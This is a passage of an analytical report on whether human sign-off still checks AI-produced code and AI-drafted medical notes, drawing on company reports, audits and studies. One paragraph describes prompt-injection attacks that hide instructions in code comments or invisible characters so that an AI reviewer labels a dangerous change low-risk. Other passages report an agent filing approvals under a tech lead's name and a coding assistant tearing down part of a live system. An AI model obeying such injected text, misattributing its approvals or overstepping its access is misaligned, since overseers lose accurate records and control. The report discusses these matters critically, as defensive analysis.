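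Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that their comparison is not a causal estimate. More direct evidence of what people would have caught comes from experts at Meta, who examined all the incidents. A footnote reports that none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a human reviewer would not have caught the faults behind them. That would favour RADAR, but the paper gives neither the number of incidents nor the experts' criteria.

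### A fair comparison

A fair test would use only changes that pass the exclusion rules and the risk score, and randomly assign each one to the AI or a person for review, so that the two groups are about equally risky. To measure what human review adds to AI review, a company could randomly select some of the changes the AI has approved for a person to review too.

A test would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the rates in the invented example, 1.0% and 0.3%. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect that many quickly. Vercel's repository gets about 400 pull requests a week, so it would need nearly 12 weeks even if all of them were eligible. Ideally, someone would also examine a random sample from both groups without knowing who had approved each change, because counting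 reverts misses faults that nobody noticed.

Meta could also remove much of the selection problem with data it already has, by comparing only the changes close to the risk threshold. Those just inside it can go through on the AI's approval and those just outside it go to people, though their risk is nearly the same. Following the changes ranked between 25% and 50%, which needed a human reviewer under the old threshold and could merge without one under the new, would also remove much of the problem.

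Vercel came closer to a fair comparison. Its repository holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and customer dashboards. Every pull request used to need human approval, and more than half of the approvals came without a comment. Vercel introduced auto-approval in three phases. First, the model labelled every change without showing engineers the labels, while the company spent about three weeks refining the model's instructions. Then engineers could see the labels and the reasons for them, and report mistakes. In the last phase, low-risk changes no longer needed a human reviewer. The company had decided in advance to stop if the revert rate exceeded three times its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks tripled, or if engineers turned against the system.

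Human review of low-risk changes was optional at Vercel. In its comparison, the company reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed. It concluded that skipping review "made no measurable difference". This compares low-risk changes with each other, which Meta's figures don't do. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they were unsure about.

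The sample was also too small to measure much. If skipping review had no effect, both reverts would have fallen in the reviewed group about 19% of the time by chance. None of the 671 changes that skipped review were reverted, but that is consistent with a revert rate of up to about 0.45%, which is higher than the rate in the reviewed group.

Vercel has better evidence that auto-approval freed reviewers for riskier work. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk changes whose review raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, though the AI's warnings may have prompted some of those concerns, because the AI now comments on every high-risk change. The share of high-risk changes that people approved after barely looking at them stayed at about 12%.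 One high-risk change caused an incident during the experiment, after the model had flagged it and a person had approved it.

### Intercom's revert rates

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that AI approves over 19% of the company's pull requests with no human reviewer. Several AI agents divide the review. For example, one checks whether the code matches its description, another looks for logical errors, and another looks for safety problems. The system refuses large changes, which pushes engineers to split their work into pieces that are easier to test and undo.

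In the post, Intercom reports revert rates of 0.53% for AI-written backend code, which runs on the company's servers, and 5.39% for human-written backend code. For the frontend, the part that customers see, the rates are 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents these rates as evidence for its automated approval, but they compare code by who wrote it rather than who approved it. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests and the AI approves about 19%, so people must have approved most of the AI-written code behind the low revert rates. The few changes that engineers still write by hand may also be the hardest.

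Intercom also points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that had caused an outage. This shows that human review misses faults, but not that AI review misses fewer. When a company requires human approval for every change, any change that causes an outage will be one that a person approved.

### Five hundred approvals without an incident

Customer.io's AI approved 500 pull requests over three months with no production incidents, according to Bates. By the method for clean samples, this rules out incident rates above about 0.6% at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.6% would mean about three incidents in 500 pull requests, so the record is good news but still compatible with up to about one incident a month at the same volume.

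Whether one a month would be acceptable depends on how often similar changes caused incidents when people approved them, and Bates gives no such figure. Routine changes might well cause an incident only once in a thousand. If so, 500 approvals in a row would pass without an incident about 61% of the time, even if the AI caught nothing that people would have missed. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 approvals without an incident.

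Intercom's pilot has the same weakness. It covered just over 100 pull requests, and none were reverted. If those pull requests had the 0.53% revert rate that Intercom reports for AI-written backend code in general, a pilot of 100 would have had a 59% chance of no reverts.

An incident count also misses faults that don't break anything. Bates describes one that Customer.io's system caught. A developer wrote a job that sent a record of each user's activity to an outside service. The record included the user's full profile, so the service would also have stored names and email addresses. The code worked and its tests passed. If the AI had approved it, the company would have leaked personal data while still counting no production incidents.

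A short clean record is also weak evidence that an AI reviewer can withstand deliberate attacks. Someone can hide instructions to the AI in a code comment or in invisible characters. Vercel strips out invisible characters and never auto-approves changes from authors it doesn't trust. It says the worst outcome of a successful attack is the auto-approval of one low-risk pull request. That seems too optimistic, since the attacker's aim would be to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk. Fixed exclusion rules help because hidden instructions can't influence them.

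### What a security auditor checks

Companies that sell software to other businesses often have to show that they control changes to their code. In the United States they commonly do so with a SOC 2 report, under a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A licensed accountant examines the company's controls and writes a report that the company can share with customers. As arc42's *SOC 2* points out, this report is not a certificate. Accenture's *SOC 2* explains that the more demanding version, Type II, typically covers six to twelve months, and that auditors look for evidence that the company tested its changes before release and kept the results.

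The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), which SOC 2 audits use, require a company to authorize, test and approve changes. The guidance for this requirement calls for a process "to approve system changes prior to implementation" but doesn't mention a human reviewer, although many engineers assume that SOC 2 requires a second person to approve every change. A company doesn't have to meet every point of the guidance, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). The auditor assesses whether the company's own controls suit its commitments and work as intended.

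This allowed Intercom to replace human approval. Before expanding auto-approval, the company worked with its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that the automated reviews and their records would satisfy SOC 2 and several other standards. Every AI approval gets a label and a searchable log containing the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge. Intercom believes an auditor needs the same evidence whether a person or an AI approves a change. Vercel involved its head of compliance from the start and reached a similar conclusion.

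Separation of duties is harder to satisfy. The institute revised its guidance in 2022, and Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* interprets the revision as barring people from approving or testing their own work. In the first four weeks of Intercom's wider rollout, its AI system approved 497 changes written by Anthropic's Claude. Using two AI agents may satisfy a rule about separate roles, but if both run on the same model, they may miss the same errors, a problem the rule was not written to address.

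Auditors also need to know who made each decision. Adam Manji, the technical lead at the financial startup Bashi AI, examined the company's merges and found that 71 of 263 rested only on approvals that an AI agent had filed under Manji's name. The code-hosting site attributed these approvals to Manji, who had not noted which approvals were personal decisions. These details come from Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-written summary of Manji's paper. Giving each agent its own account would show which approvals came from an agent, but it would not improve the reviews.

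A SOC 2 report can therefore give customers some confidence that a company follows its approval process, but it is weak evidence of how many faults the process catches. Vercel's records have improved, as the company argues, because every change now has a written risk assessment where before there was often just a click. These assessments make mistakes easier to investigate, but the model writes an equally fluent explanation when it gets the risk wrong.

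### Is human inspection obsolete?

The companies described so far all keep human reviewers for riskier changes. Monperrus also wants to keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, but argues that it is now a waste for the vast majority of changes. Monperrus sees having AI write code that people must review as a dead end, because people can't keep up with the volume or provide real assurance. AI-written code looks plausible, and its mistakes are hard to see in a list of changed lines. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and AI reviewers leave fewer faults for people to find as the tools improve.

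The argument about volume is strong, and the growth in silent approvals at the company with the 2x target supports it. The argument about assurance has weaker support. Monperrus claims that reviews of agents' code become rubber stamps, but cites work from 2015, before coding agents existed. Vercel makes a similar claim from its own data, calling mandatory review "theater" because 52% of reviews produced no comments. But a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may also leave no comment, and the deterrent effect of review doesn't depend on comments.

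Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a fault, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes through. AI models' errors overlap, which would limit how much this helps. Monperrus would rely on design documents and dedicated reviews to find architectural problems, arguing that people reading individual changes rarely catch them anyway.

The main reply is that review does more than find faults. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of how AI affects code review from a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads written by practitioners. One of its central concepts is comprehension debt, the gap that grows when a team keeps adding code that its members don't understand. In this theory, AI can make software better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organizes review. They treat the theory as a set of hypotheses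 to test.

Even teams that have automated much of their review value it as a way to share knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Code team lets some changes merge without human approval, but Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, counts shared understanding of the code as one of review's two purposes. At Vercel, people voluntarily reviewed 43% of low-risk changes, and the company thinks some teams did so to share knowledge. However, 70% of those reviews had no comments, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge they spread.

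Monperrus's answer is to have an AI agent give explanations on request, which works for a developer who knows what to ask. But reviewers sometimes learn about changes they would never have thought to ask about. Routine changes may also matter because they give newcomers a manageable way to learn how a system works. If AI handles all of them, people may be less prepared for the difficult changes that still reach them. Adams and colleagues recognize this trade-off but consider it favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review. They expect that the balance may shift as automation expands. They mention a network analysis that supports their view but give no figures from it. RADAR's option to merge first and have a colleague read the change later would preserve some of the learning without delaying the release.

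It is easier to make an engineer responsible for a change than to ensure that they understand it. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, even if AI wrote and approved it. New code reaches customers an average of 12 minutes after merging, so an engineer who notices a failure can probably undo it quickly. The rule helps less with faults that stay hidden. An engineer can't roll back a leak of customers' email addresses, and one who hasn't read the code is unlikely to spot the leak while watching the system run normally.

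## When have organizations tightened review instead of loosening it?

Companies such as Vercel and Intercom responded to the growing volume of code by having people review less of it, but other organizations made review stricter. Amazon reportedly did so after a run of outages, although the company disputes how much AI contributed to them and whether it tightened the rules for AI-assisted work. Many open-source projects tightened review because outsiders were sending them code that took longer to check than to produce.

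### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours in early March 2026, and the company blamed a faulty software deployment. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, then asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. His briefing note said junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper also saw two versions of a document for the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

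Amazon rejects most of this account. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In its own statement, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false, and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

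Both sides agree that the outages happened, that they were discussed at the meeting and that an AI tool played a part in one of them. It is unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect. Amazon denied the requirement in its statement but did not address the contents of Treadwell's note, so the note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped or changed.

NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that Amazon announced a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Under it, engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them. If the rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped, Amazon could truthfully deny a special requirement for AI users while still reviewing their work more strictly. Such a rule would also fit the "controlled friction" that, according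 to CNBC, Treadwell promised for the most critical parts of the shopping site. A 90-day rule that began in March would have ended in June unless Amazon extended it.

Some later accounts left out the dispute. Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents* states as fact that Amazon introduced extra senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, and advises other companies to require such reviews for business-critical work.

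Amazon has acknowledged introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an outage in December 2025. The outage took down a service in one region that shows cloud customers what they are spending. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, attributes it to Kiro, the company's AI coding assistant, which tore down and replaced part of a live system. Amazon blames misconfigured access permissions and says the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Peer review seems sensible on either account, since a person with the wrong permissions can do the same damage as an AI agent.

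Amazon has since continued to promote AI coding. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents an October memo that urges engineers to start using AI in their daily work as soon as possible. The memo also calls counts of AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures that could do harm if managers treat them as targets, though it says they have correlated well with results so far. A target for the number of reviews would be especially risky for a review checkpoint, because reviewers could meet it most easily by approving changes faster.

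### New rules for outside contributors

Open-source projects usually let anyone propose a change, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what to merge. Over the past two years, many projects have written policies on AI-assisted contributions. According to *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), these policies aim to protect maintainers' scarce attention, keep someone accountable for each contribution, address legal and quality concerns, and preserve ways for newcomers to learn.

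Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and added those of 36 well-known projects and organizations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. However, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code. In addition, 48.8% require disclosure of AI use, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable for the result. The researchers also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy and found that projects had already revised about half of them. The revisions included tighter quality controls and new rules for AI-generated reviews.

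Projects differ on how contributors should disclose AI use. The Linux kernel and LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to the record of a change. Some other projects forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that certain agents add by default. A contributor who follows one project's rules can accidentally break another's.

Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI submissions. The most common was closing pull requests aggressively (48.4%), followed by banning users (20.8%) and disallowing fully autonomous agents (13.8%). These percentages are shares of the countermeasures, not of the projects. About 91 of the countermeasures were aggressive closing, so at most a third of the 281 policies include it.

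Treude and Baltes report that the Rust programming language project accepts AI-generated changes only if contributors disclose them and arrange them in advance, and only for noncritical code that is high-quality and well tested. Reviewers may close pull requests that break these rules, "no questions asked".

Other projects restrict who can submit code. The Ghostty terminal project automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. The Ladybird web browser project takes code changes only from its maintainers. OpenAI accepts no outside code in the repository for its coding agent, Codex. GitHub has made such restrictions easier by letting maintainers turn off pull requests, or cap how many an outsider can have open at once, with exceptions for people they trust. In the 50 documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed, restriction was the response projects most often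 reported adopting.

### A flood of submissions, or a shift in who does the work?

The average increase in pull requests due to AI is modest, although maintainers often describe AI-generated submissions as a flood. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) estimated how many pull requests 294 repositories would have received without AI and compared this with the actual number. Together, the repositories received about 520 more a week than estimated, or fewer than two each on average. Some may have received far more.

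The change in what maintainers accepted was larger for people who contributed to a project only once. They submitted 5.84% more pull requests than expected, but the share that maintainers merged was 18.18% lower than expected, which implies that roughly 13% fewer of their changes were merged. For everyone else, the merged share was only 3.45% lower. The data don't show whether submissions got worse or maintainers became warier.

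Maintainers' statements suggest that their main complaint is about effort. Treude and Baltes reviewed nine maintainer documents and found the question of what contributors owe a project in all nine, and accountability in seven. None cited volume or infrastructure load. Ghostty's maintainers wrote that AI agents had "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" that used to limit careless contributions. Writing a plausible change once took enough work to deter most people from sending a bad one, and maintainers could treat that work as a sign that the author was serious.

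For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers about AI-written pull requests. They recruited developers from projects with known agent activity, other established open-source projects and LinkedIn, and analyzed 239 responses from 31 countries. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since such work became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were at least a minor problem for 60.7% and a major one for 25.9%.

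The researchers then asked how likely respondents were to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automatic tests passed. Respondents answered first for human-written changes and then for AI-generated ones. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the eight kinds.

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
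| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. Tests often miss subtle changes in behavior, so a reviewer who accepts a refactoring on trust relies on the author's understanding of the code. With AI-generated code, the reviewer can't assume that the person who submitted it understands it.

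The table probably exaggerates the effect of AI authorship. The AI question always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds. The respondents also chose to take part, and people annoyed by AI submissions may have been keener to answer. Of the 3,873 developers whose email addresses the researchers had found, at most 239 (about 6%) responded, since some respondents may have come through LinkedIn instead.

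The survey also didn't measure how long reviews took, so it's unclear how much time tighter review adds. Of the 128 respondents who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 45.3% said that code with little visible human work pushed them towards auditing the change instead of helping its author. One wrote, "It feels like they are treating the reviewer as a human debugger". If many reviewers react this way, review may still catch errors while doing less to spread knowledge.

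### Does a stricter rule give stronger review?

An extra sign-off takes time from people who were already short of it. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* cited Amazon's staff cuts in making this objection to the company's reported rule, which the article assumed was in force. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg. The general objection is sound, but these totals don't show how many senior engineers were left to review code, since the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers.

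A second review may help even without extra staff. If one reviewer catches 60% of faults in an hour, two reviewers with half an hour each would do as well if each caught 37% and their misses were independent (1 − 0.63² ≈ 0.60). If they always missed the same faults, each would have to catch 60% in half the time. Two hurried reviews can therefore beat one careful one, but probably not when the second reviewer sees the first approval and trusts it, as happens with primed checks on hospital wards. A senior engineer may also notice problems that a junior one can't, such as an out-of-date wiki page.

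A rule that applies only to AI-assisted work also requires someone to recognize that AI was used. In the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, the tool advised an engineer but did not write the code. A rule about AI-written code would not have covered that change, and a rule about AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had mentioned the advice. A rule for critical systems avoids this problem because the company already knows which system a change affects.

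Disclosure rules also depend on honesty, and the survey suggests a reason for contributors to conceal AI use. Reviewers said they were less willing to accept AI-generated changes of every kind, so a careful contributor who discloses AI use may get a harsher review than a careless one who doesn't. Rahman and colleagues consider disclosure alone too weak and want contributors to show what AI generated, what a person revised, which checks they ran and who will maintain the code. However, an AI agent could write much of that account too. When judging a newcomer's AI-generated work, 82.4% of the reviewers surveyed rated how the contributor responds to feedback as highly influential, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. Agents can also draft replies, so responses to feedback may become a less reliable sign of understanding.

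Even so, a disclosure rule can save maintainers time by giving them a reason to close a pull request without first proving that the code is bad. Unlike a second sign-off, it can reduce the number of changes that reach a reviewer, leaving more time for each remaining change.

There is little evidence on whether any of these policies improves review. None of the measurements in the documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed tested this. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. It also found differences in code quality, but Rahman and colleagues don't give the direction. These findings are associations, and projects that write a policy may already have had more attentive maintainers. A better test would follow projects before and after they adopted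 a policy and compare them with similar projects that didn't adopt one.

Restricting outsiders has a clearer drawback. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which casual contributors were about 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits (recorded changes). A project that shuts them out would lose little code at first. But maintainers have traditionally recruited outsiders whose work they had seen, and Treude and Baltes warn that restrictions may remove the activity through which newcomers become known. The harm might appear only years later, when the current maintainers want to leave.

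Maintainers reply that they aren't obliged to give an hour of unpaid attention to everyone who spends a minute on a prompt, and that restrictions protect the time they need for serious contributors. Ghostty's vouching system still admits outsiders who first earn a maintainer's trust. The Codex maintainers argue that they no longer need outsiders' code, because implementation "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". That is a good reason for a company with paid engineers to refuse outside code, but a weaker one for a volunteer project, which needs future maintainers as well as code.

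Reviewers seem to prefer a less drastic response than closing submissions. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents about newcomers who appeared to be submitting AI output and moving on. Only 12.6% would close work that looked like unmodified AI output, while more than half (55.6%) would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change. Respondents may have answered this way to appear fair. Asking each newcomer to explain a change also takes time, which may be why projects with long queues choose blunter rules.

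## Does a clinician's signature still show that the medical note was checked?

Before ambient scribes, most clinicians wrote their own notes, from memory or from a few words jotted down during the visit, and the signature identified the author. Usually nobody else checked the note, but to write it the clinician had to recall the visit and decide what mattered. An ambient scribe records the visit and drafts the note, which the clinician edits and signs. The signature now implies that the clinician has checked the software's draft, although a clinician can sign it without reading it.

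Using an AI scribe adds a checkpoint in one way, because the clinician who signs the note no longer drafts it. But writing the note was also a way of thinking about the patient. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), does not use the scribe's version of the assessment and plan, the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and next steps. "Writing IS part of my process for critical thinking", Yazdany explained in slides for an April 2026 workshop, which appear alongside Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*.

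### Where errors enter a note

An AI scribe can only use what is said aloud. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and found that some now do part of the documentation work during the visit by changing how they talk. When a patient points to a rash, some clinicians say which arm it is on. Others narrate the physical examination as they do it.

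The software then turns the sound into text and labels who said what. The clinicians had seen a spouse's transplant appear in a patient's history. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a chemotherapy order for another patient, and the order appeared in the draft note.

A language model then writes the note from the transcript, and it can change the meaning even when the transcript is correct. When one clinician said "possibly" about a diagnosis, the note stated it as definite. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* quotes Rebecca Andrews, a physician whose patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe recorded that the patient was a vegetarian.

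| Step | Example of an error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Noise covers a word, or the patient points without speaking | The clinician |
| Transcription | A spouse's illness goes into the patient's history | The clinician, or a patient who reads the note |
| Drafting | A possible diagnosis becomes a definite one | The clinician, or software that compares the draft with the transcript |
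| Editing and signing | The clinician overlooks an error or adds one | The patient, or the next clinician |
| Reuse | An AI summary of old notes repeats the error | A clinician who asks the patient again |

Yazdany's slides describe a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The agreed plan was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." That sentence looks plausible, so only someone who remembers the decision can catch the error. Lee warns that if the clinician signs the note without catching it, the next AI summary may treat the error as confirmed history.

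The clinician's memory is not a fully independent check either, because reading the draft can influence what the clinician remembers. Hearing a dose read out primes the second nurse checking it in much the same way. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page prompts the clinician to look for them.

### How often are the drafts wrong?

Some of the best evidence from real visits comes from the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026), the physicians judged 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. They rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potentially serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it).

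| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Fabricated content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Wrong inclusion of something said in the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Fabrications were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to receive one of the two highest ratings (22% versus 11%). The errors rated 4 included an unplanned instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain and a false statement that a patient had diabetes.

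The physicians had been in the room, so they could recognize a false statement without a recording, but they would not have noticed when a draft left out something they had also forgotten. Most rated fewer drafts than the researchers asked for, and they may have skipped their busiest days.

These error rates are for drafts, and the study doesn't report how many errors remained after physicians edited them. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error. Where editing data were available, physicians had left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. If those drafts were as likely as the rest to contain a potentially serious error, about 60 notes entered patients' records with one that nobody had tried to fix. The true number may be lower, because physicians had good reason to leave accurate drafts alone. But the estimate also excludes notes in which a physician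 corrected a drug name and missed a serious error elsewhere.

Newer products still make mistakes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, none with real patients, and collected most of the notes in August 2026. An AI model searched the 565 notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each one it found. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have prevented some errors, such as invented names and dates. When errors of this kind are excluded, the rate is 24.8%.

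The error rate depended heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues replaced the model's strict instruction with a lenient one for a sample of the notes, the share of suspected errors the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a confirmed error. A hospital that compares two vendors' published error rates therefore learns little unless the same reviewer applied the same standard to both.

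In a vendor's study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without it found them in 6.2%. Clinicians who sign notes between appointments might find even fewer. However, some of the errors the software flagged may have been trivial.

Notes written by people contain errors too. In another vendor's comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, raters found fabricated content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In an independent comparison, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes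 scored higher in every case.

The gap between clinicians' and AI scribes' scores varied with the conditions. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for clinicians and 20.3 for scribes on a back pain visit with background noise. When the patient and clinician wore masks, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8. Two other visits included accented speech, according to NEJM Clinician, so the test visits may have been harder for scribes than ordinary clinic visits.

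Five simulated visits can't represent the range of real ones. The clinicians could also concentrate on a recording, with no patients waiting. The raters scored the scribes' unedited drafts, so the study shows that drafts need checking but not how good a note is after a clinician corrects it.

The rating scale has also performed poorly. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same emergency department note barely agreed (a correlation of 0.07). This is a reason to distrust small differences between scores. But it is unlikely to explain why the notes written by people scored higher in all five cases, since raters who didn't know who wrote a note had no obvious way to favour one side.

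### What do clinicians do with the drafts?

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes at UC Irvine. Of the edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 7.2% involved tone or degree of certainty. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

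The clinicians who made these changes had clearly read at least part of the draft. But the study sampled only edited notes, so it can't show how often clinicians sign without reading.

The interviews help explain the edits. Of the 30 clinicians, 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies in the record, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or easier to read. Much editing evidently has purposes other than accuracy. One clinician, for example, had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. Clinicians who didn't mention accuracy may still check for it.

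*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found the same tendency. When clinicians replaced wording, they added uncertainty more often than they removed it. The added uncertainty protects the clinician, but it can also make the note more accurate, since AI scribes tend to present guesses as facts.

Clinicians differ widely in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 71,173 note sections from UC Irvine and grouped 207 clinicians by how much the medical and everyday terms in their notes changed between the AI draft and the signed note. Twenty-eight rewrote heavily, 175 edited moderately, and four left the terms unchanged in every section. At UC Davis, the average share of words changed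 ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

### Why light editing is hard to interpret

Physicians at UC Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in an AI scribe's draft and left nearly one draft in seven untouched. A June 2026 commentary in Medical Economics treats these figures as a sign of automation bias. It quotes a warning from Australia's health care safety commission that clinicians are prone to accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete.

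The UC Davis figures don't show that the warning came true there, though it is plausible. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so the 15% they left unedited could all have been drafts that raised no concerns. They must also have edited many drafts that contained no errors, unless the drafts they rated were unusually good.

Heavy editing doesn't prove that a clinician checked for errors either. The ear, nose and throat specialists at UC Davis gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their drafts that had editing data. They were presumably rewriting accurate notes to suit their own style or their specialty's conventions.

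Counts of added and deleted words are just as ambiguous. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 drafts and deleted 2,274. The scribe may have left out a lot and invented little, or the clinicians may have added what they remembered without checking the draft text.

A trend in how much clinicians edit might be more informative than a single figure. Among people who reviewed AI agents' code, approvals rose and comments fell with experience, and clinicians could likewise edit less as they get used to a scribe. Cho and colleagues pooled 17 months of notes and did not report any change over time. In a slide deck, Yazdany asks whether editing behavior is changing and cites a conference study, but gives no results from it. Even a clear decline in editing could mean that the drafts had improved rather than that clinicians were checking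 less carefully. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings and see whether clinicians were correcting a smaller share of the errors.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

AI scribes save some time on average, even counting whatever time clinicians spend checking the notes. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. Access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time and about one extra visit every two weeks. Work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly.

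The clinicians had been spending about 2.7 hours on documentation per eight hours, or about ten minutes per patient for a clinician who sees 16 patients in that time. After they got the scribe, documentation time fell by 16 minutes, or one minute per patient, so they still spent about nine minutes per patient.

That is enough time to check a note. The review *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. According to Yazdany's slides, the average UCSF progress note is 5,961 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, up about 5%. Reading one takes about four minutes at 240 words a minute, the speed implied by the emergency department study.

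The time data therefore don't show whether clinicians are checking the notes. Rotenstein and colleagues did not separate reading from other documentation, so the nine minutes also include writing, and many of these clinicians used the scribe for fewer than half of their notes.

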